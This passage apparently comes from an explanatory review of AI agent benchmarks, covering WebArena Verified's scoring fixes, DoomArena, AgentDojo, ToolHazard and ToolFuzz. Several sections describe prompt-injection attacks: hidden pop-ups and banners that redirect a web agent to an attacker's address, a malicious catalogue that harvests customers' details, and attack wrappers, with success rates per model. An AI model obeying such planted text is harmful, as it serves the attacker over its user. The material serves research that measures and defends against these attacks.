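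Each result also records the scorer's version, the task's revision number and two checksums, one for the scorer's code and one for the task data. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If two laboratories use the same recordings and their checksums match, they should get the same score. ServiceNow can also correct a reference answer and re-score old runs without paying for new ones.

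This makes the scoring reproducible, but not the agent's behaviour. The recording contains only the site's responses to requests the first agent made, so a second agent can't use it to try another route. It also doesn't show the page as the agent saw it. ServiceNow says its scorer can't check a page's text or layout, content that loads later, or data held only in the browser. To find out whether an agent misread a half-loaded table, the second laboratory would need screenshots and the model's output.

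The second laboratory also has to trust the first one's choice of recordings. The two checksums don't cover the recordings, so they can't reveal whether someone edited a file or submitted the best of several runs.

New runs still require the websites. If an agent scores 60 per cent on the 789 tasks that *Web$hell* could run, its score on the full set could be between 58.3 and 61.1 per cent.

### How much the corrections matter

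El Hattami and colleagues report about 11 per cent fewer false negatives on the one baseline agent they tested. They don't specify in the abstract whether this means 11 per cent of the errors or 11 percentage points. Suppose an agent completes 400 of WebArena's 812 tasks and the old scorer wrongly marks 60 of those 400, or 15 per cent, as failures. If the number of errors falls by 11 per cent, the new scorer still makes about 53, and the agent's score rises by less than one point. If the error rate falls by 11 points, to 4 per cent, the new scorer makes only 16 errors and the score rises by 5.4 points.

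The figure also may not apply to other agents, because false negatives depend on how an agent words its answers and when it stops. In the four WebArena-Lite settings that Gan and colleagues reviewed, the automatic scorer had rejected 16 to 25 per cent of the successes confirmed by the end of the review. These results are from one model on a partly repaired set of tasks. El Hattami and colleagues' abstract gives no figure for false positives. Removing false positives lowers a score, so it can cancel part of the gain from removing false negatives.

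### Why related tasks count for less

Tasks 107 and 108 both come from template 270 and differ only in their dates. An agent that can't find the orders report will probably fail both, so the second failure adds little information.

El Hattami and colleagues therefore also report an average by template. They calculate the success rate within each template and then average those rates:

score = (1/T) Σⱼ (successes in template j / tasks in template j)

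Here T is the number of templates. If an agent passes all ten tasks from one template and fails both tasks from another, its ordinary score is 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent. The average by template is 50 per cent, because the template with ten tasks no longer has five times the weight of the other.

WebArena Verified also gives 95 per cent intervals, which show how much a score might change with a different sample of similar tasks. The intervals must account for the templates. With m tasks per template and a correlation ρ between their results, N tasks carry about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At WebArena's average of 3.4 tasks per template, if ρ were 0.5, the 812 tasks would carry as much information as about 370 independent ones, and the interval around a score of 60 per cent would widen from ±3.4 to ±5.0 percentage points. Such intervals don't include the variation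 between repeated runs of the same agent.

### Two test sets with the same name

WebArena Verified Hard is a smaller set of difficult tasks for teams that can't afford to run the full benchmark. It has 137 tasks according to El Hattami and colleagues' abstract, but 258 according to ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*.

| | Workshop abstract | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 137 | 258 |
| Share of the full benchmark | 17% | 32% |
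| Reduction in the number of tasks | 83% | 68% |
| 95% interval around a score of 50%, if tasks are independent | ±8.4 points | ±6.1 points |

To choose the 258 tasks in WebArena Verified Hard, ServiceNow estimated each task's difficulty from the attempts of eight agents. It took up to three tasks from each category, or two from easy categories, and included all 48 tasks that involve several sites. It left out tasks that use only the map, citing contamination problems found during its checks. ServiceNow defined a hard task as one with a predicted success rate of 20 per cent or less, but only 48 per cent of the set meets that definition.

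The page on the larger set doesn't mention the earlier one, explain the change or give the number of tasks they share. A score of 50 per cent on "WebArena Verified Hard" could come from either set, and scores from the two sets would not be comparable.

The answer format has also changed. The fields for the type of work and the data are called "action" and "results" in the version 1.0.0 format, but "task_type" and "retrieved_data" in the later guide. An agent that still uses the old names could fail every task under a scorer that accepts only the new ones. ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, the software's download page, offers version 1.2.3, while the sample result in the guide is numbered 2.0.0. A published score should therefore be reported with the software version, the number of tasks and both checksums.

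### OSWorld-Verified

XLANG Lab made similar repairs to OSWorld. The group had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, other institutions and users still reported about 300 problems, which around ten people spent about two months fixing. Many came from live websites, which WebArena avoids by using copies. Others would have occurred even in a closed environment, such as when the set-up script started typing before a program had finished loading.

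XLANG Lab and ServiceNow handled ambiguous tasks differently. XLANG Lab mostly left the instructions alone, to keep new scores close to old ones, and made the scorer accept more solutions. In one task, for example, the agent has to join two data files, but the instructions don't specify what to do with the second header row, so the scorer now accepts every reasonable way of joining them. This approach keeps the vagueness of real requests, but the developers have to think of every valid solution. ServiceNow more often rewrote the instruction so that only one answer was correct, which makes answers easier to check but gives agents more guidance than a user normally would.

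XLANG Lab also complains that teams changed tasks on their own, sometimes to get higher scores, without reporting the faults. To appear on OSWorld's verified leaderboard, a team must have XLANG Lab run its agent or, if it belongs to a trusted institution, share the agent's trajectories and monitoring data. Teams also use their own versions of WebArena. *Surfer 2* (2025) judged its agent's WebArena answers by a majority vote of five copies of GPT-4.1. This may correct some text-matching errors, but it also means the result was scored by different rules from those of the original scorer.

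### Comparing corrected scores with older ones

Nobody can convert an old WebArena score to the new scale by adding a fixed number of points. If an agent really completes a share p of the tasks, the scorer records

recorded score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

where f is the share of successes it wrongly rejects and g is the share of failures it wrongly accepts. Suppose f is 15 per cent and g is 5 per cent. An agent that completes 60 per cent of the tasks gets a score of 53 per cent, and one that completes 20 per cent gets 21 per cent. The scorer has taken seven points from the stronger agent, given one to the weaker, and reduced the gap between them from 40 points to 32. In practice f and g also differ between agents, so corrections can change a ranking.

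Re-scoring old trajectories solves only part of the problem. Many older runs lack the recorded traffic and the structured answer that the new scorer needs. Even if someone could reconstruct these, the older agents were not given the new instructions, so they would lose points for leaving out a field they were not asked to include.

WebArena's human score of 78 per cent also comes from the original tasks and scoring, so it isn't a proper baseline for WebArena Verified. XLANG Lab used a similar baseline when it announced that the best agent on OSWorld-Verified, at 60.76 per cent, had reached 84.4 per cent of human ability. The human score of about 72 per cent came from the original OSWorld study, before the repairs.

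Gan and colleagues recommend publishing the original and corrected scores together, which shows how much of a change comes from the scoring. ServiceNow makes a similar comparison possible by keeping the original task file alongside the new one, whereas XLANG Lab put its corrected tasks in the same place as the old ones. A laboratory can run an older agent on both versions of WebArena and measure the difference, if the agent's model is still available.

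## DoomArena: adding an attacker to an existing test

WebArena and its corrected version measure whether an agent can complete a task on websites where nobody is trying to mislead it. On a real website, strangers write part of what the agent reads, such as reviews, advertisements and forum posts. An attacker can use this text to carry a prompt injection, which is written to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the page's content as one stream of text and can't reliably separate instructions from untrusted content.

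*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents software that adds an attacker to an existing test. The software is a layer over other benchmarks, including WebArena, and not a benchmark itself. It has no tasks or websites of its own, and it keeps the other benchmarks' tasks and scorers. A tester can therefore run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the attacker and compare the results.

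### The parts of an attack

The tester starts from a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can change and what they want. DoomArena turns this into four pieces of software.

| Part | What it does | Example with a customer-service agent | Example with a web agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack gateway | Puts the attack into a particular environment | A wrapper around the airline's tools and customers | A wrapper around the browser |
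| Attackable component | Names what the attacker controls | The customer | A pop-up advertisement |
| Attack choice | Selects an attack from a library | Social engineering | A hidden prompt injection |
| Success filter | Decides whether the attacker succeeded | The agent issued a refund | The browser opened the attacker's address |

Only the gateway and, usually, the success filter depend on the environment, so a tester can try the same attack in several benchmarks. Adding a new attackable component takes a few lines of code, as Boisvert and colleagues show with poisoned product reviews. They also outline a gateway for OSWorld that places a malicious file among the user's files.

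### One attacked episode

One WebArena forum task is to upvote the newest post in the deep learning section. Suppose a tester runs this task with a pop-up as the attackable component.

The gateway resets the forum as usual. When the agent chooses its first click, the gateway intercepts it before it reaches the browser. The gateway gets the attack text from the library, inserts a pop-up containing that text into the page, and then passes the click to the browser, which carries it out and returns the new page. The agent receives its normal list of numbered links and buttons with the attacker's text among them. Neither the agent's code nor the forum's code has changed.

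The text contains an instruction for the agent to visit another address before it continues. If the model follows it, its next action is to open that address, and the success filter finds the address on its list and records a successful attack. In the test, the address belongs to a server on the tester's computer, so no data leaves the sandbox. WebArena's scorer separately checks whether the agent upvoted the post.

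This success filter checks only that the agent opened the address. A real attacker would usually want more, such as private data from the page, and an agent might open the address without sending anything useful. A stricter filter would give a lower attack success rate, especially for weak agents. Laboratories can therefore compare results only if they use the same filter and the same attack text.

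### τ-bench and the four measures

Boisvert and colleagues also used τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which the agent handles customer service for an airline or an online shop. The agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model and uses tools to look up and change bookings or orders. This is more realistic than a single written request because the agent may have to ask questions and confirm details, but it adds a second model whose output can differ between attempts. Models have since come close to the maximum score on the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, although *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) found lower scores on a harder set of newly generated tasks.

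In the airline test, the attacker was the customer, who tried to get compensation or upgrades they weren't entitled to. In the retail test, the customer was honest, but the attacker controlled the product catalogue and wanted the customer's name and postcode.

Boisvert and colleagues report four measures:

- Attack success rate: the share of tasks in which the attacker's goal was reached.
- Task success without attack: the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attacker.
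- Task success under attack: the share it completes when the attacker is present.
- Stealth rate: the share of tasks in which the attack succeeds and the agent also completes the user's task.

The stealth rate matters because a user who gets what they asked for has little reason to look for a problem. It also shows how the other rates overlap. With the malicious catalogue, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 34.8 per cent of trials, the agent completed the customer's task in 39.1 per cent, and both happened in 14.8 per cent. So only the attacker succeeded in 20.0 per cent of trials, only the customer did in 24.3 per cent, and neither did in 40.9 per cent.

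### Results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They covered 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, each run three times, as well as 114 tasks on WebArena's forum and 192 in its shop. The table gives the results in per cent, without any defence.

| Test and attack | Model | Attack success | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Stealth |
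|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, malicious customer | GPT-4o | 29.3 | 47.3 | 32.0 | 1.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.7 | 44.0 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| Retail, malicious catalogue | GPT-4o | 34.8 | 51.3 | 39.1 | 14.8 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1 | 67.2 | 48.4 | 18.0 |
| Forum, banner | GPT-4o | 80.7 | 21.2 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5 | 26.3 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Forum, pop-up | GPT-4o | 97.4 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
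| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.5 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shop, pop-up | GPT-4o | 92.7 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.7 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row shows why one measure isn't enough. Claude resisted the pop-up in 57 per cent of the shop tasks, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-4o, but it didn't complete a single task while the pop-up was there. An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working would have succeeded every time.

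The 97.4 per cent figure for pop-ups on the forum has a margin of 1.5 points, which reflects the number of tasks. The paper's appendix gives only one text for each kind of attack on the web agents, so the margin shows how much the result might change with other forum tasks but not with another text.

The web results also depend on how the agent reads the page. The attacker hid the text in parts of the page that are invisible to people but appear in the accessibility tree, the text list these agents read. An agent that works only from screenshots would not receive it. For OSWorld, where agents look at the screen, Boisvert and colleagues drew the pop-up into the screenshot and recorded attack success rates of 78.6 per cent for GPT-4o and 22.9 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

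### A defence that also stops the task

Boisvert and colleagues tested a defence in which a second copy of GPT-4o acts as a judge. The judge checks what the agent receives for content designed to manipulate an agent. If it finds any, the agent abandons the task, which then counts as failed.

On both WebArena sites, the judge cut the success rate of every attack to 0 per cent. Task success under attack was also 0 per cent, because the judge stopped every task that contained an attack. An agent that refused to do anything would get the same two scores. The judge differs from such an agent when there is no attack. In that case, GPT-4o's task success on the forum was 18.6 per cent with the judge and 21.2 per cent without it.

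Whether the judge is worth using depends on how common attacks are. If one forum task in a hundred contained the malicious banner, GPT-4o would complete about 21.1 per cent of all tasks without the judge and 18.4 per cent with it. The judge would prevent a successful attack in about 0.8 per cent of all tasks. That could be worthwhile for an agent with access to a bank account but not for one that only reads public pages.

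The 0 per cent also comes from repeated tests of the same few texts, so it doesn't show that the judge would recognise different ones. The judge was much less effective against the dishonest airline customer, where it reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o only from 29.3 to 22.7 per cent. A likely reason is that an improper request for compensation looks much like an ordinary complaint.

Boisvert and colleagues found Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, largely ineffective. They had set it to report only one of its 14 categories, the misuse of programs that run code, and that category doesn't describe these attacks well. They did not test other settings, so the result applies only to this one.

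### Checking the paper's comparisons

In DoomArena's tests on τ-bench, attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time when the attacker controlled the customer in airline tasks, and 39.1 per cent when the attacker controlled the catalogue in retail tasks. Boisvert and colleagues use these figures to show how much the threat model matters, but describe both as airline results. The agents' scaffolds also differed, since the airline agent called its tools directly and the retail agent used ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions. Because the attacker, the tasks and the scaffold all changed, nobody can tell from the comparison how much each contributed. For GPT-4o, the same changes raised attack success only from 29.3 to 34.8 per cent.

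The main results table also contains an error. For GPT-4o with the judge on the retail tasks, it gives the values that the appendix lists for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. The project's web page repeats the mistake.

| GPT-4o with the judge | Main table | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue attack: attack success | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| Catalogue attack: task success, no attack | 15.9% | 48.1% |
| Combined attack: attack success | 21.9% | 28.2% |
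| Combined attack: task success, no attack | 12.8% | 48.8% |

The error makes the judge look more effective and far more harmful than it was. According to the main table, adding the judge reduces GPT-4o's success on ordinary retail tasks from 51.3 to 15.9 per cent. In the appendix, success falls only to 48.1 per cent, a drop within the margin of error. A laboratory that repeated the experiment and compared its results with the main table would wrongly conclude that it had failed to reproduce them.

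Boisvert and colleagues conclude that combined attacks often strengthen each other. They cite the retail tasks, where attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 70.8 per cent of the time when both the customer and the catalogue were malicious. But this figure counts only trials in which both attacks ran. The margins of error on the task success rates match a sample of about 160 trials, less than half of the 345 for the catalogue attack alone. If no attack succeeded in the excluded trials, the rate over all 345 would be about 33 per cent, slightly below that of the catalogue attack alone. The selection of trials could therefore explain all of the apparent doubling in attack success when the catalogue attack is combined with a malicious customer.

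The WebArena results are better evidence because they count every task. In the shop, banners succeeded against Claude in 40.6 per cent of tasks and pop-ups in 42.7 per cent. If the two worked independently, at least one would succeed in about 66 per cent of tasks, but together they succeeded in 97.4 per cent. For GPT-4o, adding banners to pop-ups barely changed the success rate, from 92.7 to 92.2 per cent. Attacks can therefore strengthen each other, but whether they do depends on the model.

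The project page says GPT-4o was more vulnerable than Claude to both the customer and the catalogue, but in its own table Claude has the higher rate for the catalogue, 39.1 per cent against 34.8. With 345 trials each, a gap of four points could easily be chance, though the gap in the airline test, 2.7 against 29.3 per cent, is too large for that.

### AgentDojo, and moving the same text to another place

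Most later studies of prompt injection use AgentDojo, also from 2024. It has its own environments for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, such as sending money to the wrong account. A program checks the tool calls and the final state of the environment to see whether the agent carried out either task.

Boisvert and colleagues object that AgentDojo works only with its own tasks, while DoomArena can use the benchmarks that companies already report. That makes DoomArena's results easier to relate to published scores. But AgentDojo is one fixed package, so two teams that report results on it are more likely to have run the same test. With DoomArena, each team chooses the benchmark, the attacks and the success filter, and has to publish all of them.

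AgentDojo also made possible a controlled comparison, which DoomArena's 2.7 and 39.1 per cent could not provide. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with identical attack text placed either at the end of a tool's reply or in the tool's description, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. The tasks, the harness and the rule for success stayed the same.

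The move changed the results greatly for some models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 8.8 per cent of cases through the reply and 74.6 per cent through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9 and 6.8 per cent. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9 per cent) changed order, so the safer model in one test was the less safe one in the other. Two unrelated rankings would reverse half the pairs on average, and the 95 per cent interval for the share reversed, 39.7 to 52.6 per cent, includes 50 per cent.

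For most models, though, testing only tool replies missed little. The median model was only 1.4 points more vulnerable in its worse condition than in the usual test of replies. The two large exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash, at 65.8 points, and GPT-5.4, at 29.4. A buyer comparing the safety of two models can't rely on one kind of test, but a low score doesn't always mean that the test missed a serious weakness.

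The location of the attack text also affected how well defences worked. Repeating the user's request after each tool reply worked well against attacks in tool replies but left agents much more exposed to attacks in tool descriptions. A filter that removed tools with suspicious descriptions worked against both.

### Later work on DoomArena's attacks

Two later studies reused parts of DoomArena. One of them, *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025), tried a defence that doesn't stop the task. A small model reads the user's request and the numbered lines of the page, then gives the main model only the lines that seem relevant. In tests that included banner and pop-up attacks, a variant of this agent greatly reduced attack success while keeping its task success when there was no attack. Text about a supposed security check has nothing to do with upvoting a post, so the filter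 can remove it. But an attacker who knew about the filter would write text that mentioned the post, and the filter might keep it.

*CausalArmor* (2026) tested another defence on DoomArena's 115 retail tasks, and ran each with five random seeds because the set is small. Its attacker could read the whole conversation between the customer and the agent, adjust the attack text to it, and delete information from the shop's database. If the attacker has deleted a record the agent needs, the agent can't complete the customer's task, however well it resists the attack. *CausalArmor* therefore left out task success under attack, one of DoomArena's four measures, and reported task success without attack and the attack success rate.

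*PI-Hunter* (2026) describes one extension of AgentDojo, AgentDyn, which adds 60 harder tasks and 560 attack cases. *PIArena* (2026) built defences that a tester can move between benchmarks and ran them on AgentDojo, AgentDyn and two others. Every defence either made the agent worse at its tasks or let too many attacks succeed. For one of the four benchmarks, a web benchmark called WASP, *PIArena* gave the model a single saved page and scored its response. This is much easier to repeat than a full episode, but it can't show whether the agent would have noticed the problem two steps later.

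### ToolHazard and newer models

DoomArena and AgentDojo rely on environments that people wrote by hand. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write them instead. One model wrote programs that imitate services with data and tools, and two others tested the programs and discarded the faulty ones. To place its attack, an attacker model then searched each environment for text fields, such as comments or emails, that one tool could write and another could read. It kept only fields that an agent had read during a normal attempt. This makes an agent more likely to reach the attack, although another agent might still take a different route.

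The resulting benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 environments with 512 tools, and an average task takes about 16 steps. Mou and colleagues presented the attacker's instruction in six standard forms, which they call wrappers. Programs check the final state of the environment, so scoring doesn't need a language model. An agent that carries out part of the attacker's task gets partial credit, so the scores aren't directly comparable with DoomArena's.

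| Wrapper | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic combined | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Important template | 70.6% | 51.5% | 23.1% | 73.3% |
| Multi-turn | 58.0% | 33.4% | 24.2% | 73.3% |
| Decision hijacking | 50.1% | 44.8% | 36.3% | 75.0% |
| Reasoning criteria | 30.4% | 45.0% | 63.2% | 40.0% |
| Tool selection | 75.6% | 59.1% | 32.6% | 73.3% |

A laboratory that used only the "basic combined" wrapper would find all four models almost immune, but with "tool selection" it would find that GPT-5 followed the attacker more than half the time. Which model looks safer also depends on the wrapper. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GPT-5 on four wrappers but clearly worse on "reasoning criteria".

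Mou and colleagues conclude that newer models are somewhat safer than older ones from the same company. This holds for most wrappers, but "reasoning criteria" worked better on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.1, and its success rate rose from 32.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 63.2 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also say that attacks consistently made agents worse at the user's own task. GPT-4.1 did fall from 78.6 to 41.3 per cent under the multi-turn attack, but Gemini 3.1 Pro never fell by more than three points from its 82.8 per cent.

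Attack success also depended on details that a tester might not think to report. Attacks succeeded more often when the agent encountered them early in the task, when they appeared near the end of a tool's reply, and when the reply was ordinary text rather than a structured format such as JSON. Two laboratories testing the same model with the same attack text could therefore get different results if their tools format replies differently.

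Another laboratory may also have trouble getting the material, because Mou and colleagues describe all the core resources as public but their ethics statement restricts the dataset to authorised researchers. They present the benchmark as a stress test and warn against reading its scores as estimates of the risk in real systems.

### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

DoomArena supports fixed and adaptive attacks. The simplest fixed attack is a list of texts that the gateway inserts one after another. A second team with the list can present the same texts at the same steps, so any difference in the results must come from something else, such as the model or randomness in its output.

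Such attacks become less useful as models change. The "basic combined" wrapper resembles attacks in earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and by 2026 it hardly worked on any large model in Mou and colleagues' test. Developers can also train models on published attacks. Mou and colleagues did this with a separate set of 60 environments, and the success rate of attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 14.2 to 7.2 per cent on AgentDojo, which was not part of the training. They report that the trained models also resisted unfamiliar kinds of attack. But a low score on an old attack doesn't by itself show whether a model has become more secure in general or has only learned to recognise that attack.

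An adaptive attacker changes its text in response to what the agent does, as a real attacker would. In DoomArena, the attacker can be a language model that reads the conversation and writes the next message. The tester gives it a style of attack, a goal, a description of the agent's tools and, optionally, examples of earlier attempts that worked or failed. To repeat the test, a second team needs all of these and the same attacker model. Even then, the agent, the customer and the attacker on τ-bench are all models whose outputs vary randomly in each episode, so the second team can at best reproduce the average over many episodes.

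The result also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without that number. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) counts an attack as successful if any of up to ten attempts works. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, this measure would give 65 per cent, while a test with one attempt would give 10 per cent. *PromptArmor* (2025) counts a success if any of four different attacks works, and calls this the combined rate. DoomArena uses "combined" to mean that two attacks are present in the same episode.

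Some adaptive methods work only on certain models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used two on AgentDojo. One uses calculations from inside the model to adjust the attack text, so it requires a model that anyone can download, such as Gemma 3 or Qwen 3. The other only sends queries and reads the responses, so it also works on GPT-5. Outsiders can't run the first method on a commercial model, so they can't check a score that a company reports from it.

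A tester can save the texts that an adaptive attacker produced and replay them against another agent. This makes the test repeatable, but the attack no longer adapts to the agent being tested. If the second agent resists, the tester learns only that texts written for the first agent don't work on it. Replays are useful for checking whether an update has made the original agent more vulnerable. To support a claim that an agent is secure, a tester needs to run a new adaptive attack and publish the attacker's model, instructions and number of attempts with the result.

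## ToolFuzz: finding the requests on which an agent's tools fail

A tool's description can mislead an agent even when nobody is attacking it. The model sees only the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs the tool accepts, not the program behind it. It uses these to decide whether to call the tool and what to put in the call. If the description is wrong or incomplete, a capable model can make a reasonable call and still fail. Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025) built *ToolFuzz*, which searches for user requests that lead to such failures.

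### Faults in tool documentation

Documentation is under-specified if it leaves out something the model needs. For example, one of the tools that Milev and colleagues wrote for their tests searches a user's email and accepts only six labels, such as INBOX and SPAM. Its documentation describes the input as the label assigned to the email, but doesn't list the six labels. When a user asks for the email about their taxes labelled "finance", the model can't tell from the documentation that this label is invalid, and the tool fails if the model passes it.

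Over-specified documentation is too narrow. Another tool summarises fairy tales, and its description names *Snow White*, *Rapunzel* and several others. A model given this description may not use the tool to shorten a passage from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, although it could. Ill-specified documentation is wrong. In a tool for finding clothes, the description of the colour input is "The email of the user who sent the email."

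Faults like these are common in published tools. Many developers offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to outside software. Anyone can publish an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools through this standard. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 servers. In 3,449 (32 per cent), the documentation described the meaning of inputs incorrectly, and in 3,093 (29 per cent) it didn't explain what a tool returns.

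Wang and colleagues also altered tool descriptions to see how models' choice of tool changed. The choice depended most on whether the description made the tool's purpose clear, then on whether it was accurate. When several servers offered the same function and one had a description that met the researchers' standard, models chose that one 72 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 20 per cent.

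### Why random strings don't work

A conventional fuzzer begins with a few sample inputs, called seeds. It picks one, changes it at random, runs the program on it and checks whether the program crashes. If the changed input makes the program behave in a new way, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it again. AFL, the fuzzer that made this approach popular, counts behavior as new if the input reaches a part of the code that earlier inputs did not. Google runs fuzzers continuously on more than 1,200 open-source projects, according to *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024).

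Random changes to text rarely produce a request that a person would make. An agent that receives a string of random characters will probably ask what the user means instead of calling a tool. Crashing the tool by sending it random strings directly would reveal little about its documentation, because a model that has read the documentation might never make such a call. A conventional fuzzer would also miss wrong answers, because a program that returns a paper from 2024 when asked for papers from 2020 still finishes normally.

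### Requests that crash a tool

To find crashes, ToolFuzz starts with the tool and works back to a request. It first calls the tool directly, without a model, using realistic made-up values from the Faker library, and keeps the inputs that cause an error. For the email tool, one of these might be the label "finance". ToolFuzz then tells the agent to call the tool with exactly that input, to check whether the documentation makes clear that the input is invalid. If it does, a good model should refuse the input or correct it.

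Next, a language model uses the documentation and the failing input to write a request that an ordinary user might make and that should lead to the same call. ToolFuzz gives this request to the agent and records whether the tool fails. This last step tests whether a normal conversation can trigger the failure.

Milev and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 32 tools from LangChain, a widely used library for building agents. They chose these from 96 because the 32 need no account or access key, which makes the test easier to repeat. They also wrote 35 tools with deliberate faults, 33 for the crash test and two for wrong answers. These tools show whether the method can find known faults, but not how common such faults are.

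The ToolFuzz paper compares its method with prompting GPT-4o to write requests meant to break each tool. One version of the prompt included only the tool's name and documentation, and the other also included its source code.

| Method | Requests tried | Requests that crashed a tool | Distinct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 |
| Prompting with documentation | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 |
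| Prompting with documentation and source code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 |

ToolFuzz found about as many distinct errors as the prompting methods did, using a sixth to a ninth as many requests. The difference in effort may be smaller, because the request count leaves out the direct calls that ToolFuzz makes to a tool before it writes a request. The prompting methods may also have found most of their errors early and then kept finding the same ones. A graph of distinct errors against requests would show whether they did.

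The paper breaks the results down by type of error. On the LangChain tools, ToolFuzz found 15 combinations of a tool and a type of error, against 16 for prompting with documentation and 17 for prompting with both documentation and source code. It was better at causing failed web requests (in eight tools, against five and four) but worse at causing errors in parsing output (three tools, against nine and ten). Its overall lead came from the custom tools, where it found 22 combinations against 11 and 18. Because the methods did well on different types of error, a developer who wanted to find as many crashes as possible would use more than one.

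### Requests that produce wrong answers

To detect wrong answers from a tool that doesn't crash, ToolFuzz relies on the idea that requests with the same meaning should get the same answer. For a map search tool, a language model writes a question with blanks for the kind of place and the city, then fills them with synonyms, such as "libraries" and "public libraries", or "SF" and "San Francisco". The agent answers every version of the question.

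ToolFuzz then makes three checks:

- It compares the inputs that the agent sent to the tool, which must be identical.
- It compares the outputs, which must also be identical.
- It has a language model answer the same requests without the tool and takes the majority answer. Another call to a model scores how well the agent's response agrees with it, from 1 to 10, with 5 as the threshold.

ToolFuzz flags a set of requests only if all three checks fail.

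In one example, ToolFuzz asked for the distance by car from Paris to Lyon in five ways. Depending on the wording, the agent passed "Paris", "Paris, France" or "City of Paris" to the tool, which returned two different distances, about 465 km and about 939 km. The model's own answer was 465 km, which made the longer distance implausible. The repaired documentation requires the full name of the city and the country. The paper's appendix attributes the 465 km to "City of Paris" and the 939 km to the other four wordings, but the text of the outputs suggests the reverse.

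In another example, an agent with a tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical papers, was asked for papers from 2020 on cancer and RNA technology. The agent sent the query "cancer RNA technology 2020" and got a paper published in September 2024. PubMed has its own format for publication date ranges, but the tool's documentation described the input only as a search query. After Milev and colleagues added the date format to the documentation, the agent used it and got a paper from November 2020.

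Milev and colleagues note that the two comparisons of inputs and outputs miss an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time, and say they added the plausibility check partly to deal with this. But ToolFuzz doesn't flag a request that passes the comparisons, even if the answer is plainly implausible, so the check can remove false alarms but can't catch these errors.

ToolFuzz still raises false alarms because its comparisons are strict. It counts "Paris" and "Paris, France" as different inputs even if the tool treats them alike, and a live search may return different results for the same input a minute later. In those cases, whether ToolFuzz reports a failure depends entirely on the plausibility check, which relies on what a model learned in training. For example, ToolFuzz flagged a request for the latest findings on cancer treatment, which a model's training data can't include.

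### What the headline claims mean

Milev and colleagues checked every flagged request by hand, which allows a comparison of real errors with false alarms.

| Method | Requests tried | Flagged | Real errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 | 534 |
| Prompting with documentation | 7,308 | 124 | 11 | 113 |
| Prompting with documentation and source code | 9,701 | 178 | 15 | 163 |

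The false discovery rate is the share of flagged requests that are false alarms. ToolFuzz's rate was 46 per cent, so a developer checking its findings would waste time on almost half of them. The prompting methods did much worse, with a rate of over 90 per cent.

The abstract claims a "low false positive rate", and the third version, from 11 March 2025, keeps the phrase. A false positive rate is a different measure, the share of correctly answered requests that the method wrongly flags. The hand check covered only flagged requests, so this rate is unknown. Even if the agent had answered all 1,365 unflagged requests correctly, ToolFuzz would have wrongly flagged 534 of 1,899 correct answers, or 28 per cent. The same calculation gives less than 2 per cent for the prompting methods, because they flagged so few requests.

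The abstract also says that ToolFuzz identifies "20x more erroneous inputs" than the prompting methods. This is true only for wrong answers. ToolFuzz found 622 real errors of this kind, 57 times as many as one prompting method and 41 times as many as the other. That is about 24 times as many as the two methods combined, which may be the source of the claim. For crashes, however, the prompting methods found 7 and 11 times as many failing requests as ToolFuzz.

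*PALADIN* (2025), a paper on agents that recover from tool failures, repeats the claim without these details. It reports that ToolFuzz found over 20 times more failures across all 67 tools, and it omits the false discovery rate.

### Does repairing the documentation help?

A fault in the documentation matters only if it makes the agent worse at its work, so Milev and colleagues built a benchmark of 193 file-management tasks and another of 54 GitHub tasks. They had GPT-4o improve the original documentation twice, once with the failing requests that ToolFuzz had found and once without them. An agent built on GPT-4o mini then attempted the tasks with each version.

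| Tools | Original | Rewrite from documentation | Rewrite from documentation and source code | Rewrite with ToolFuzz's findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
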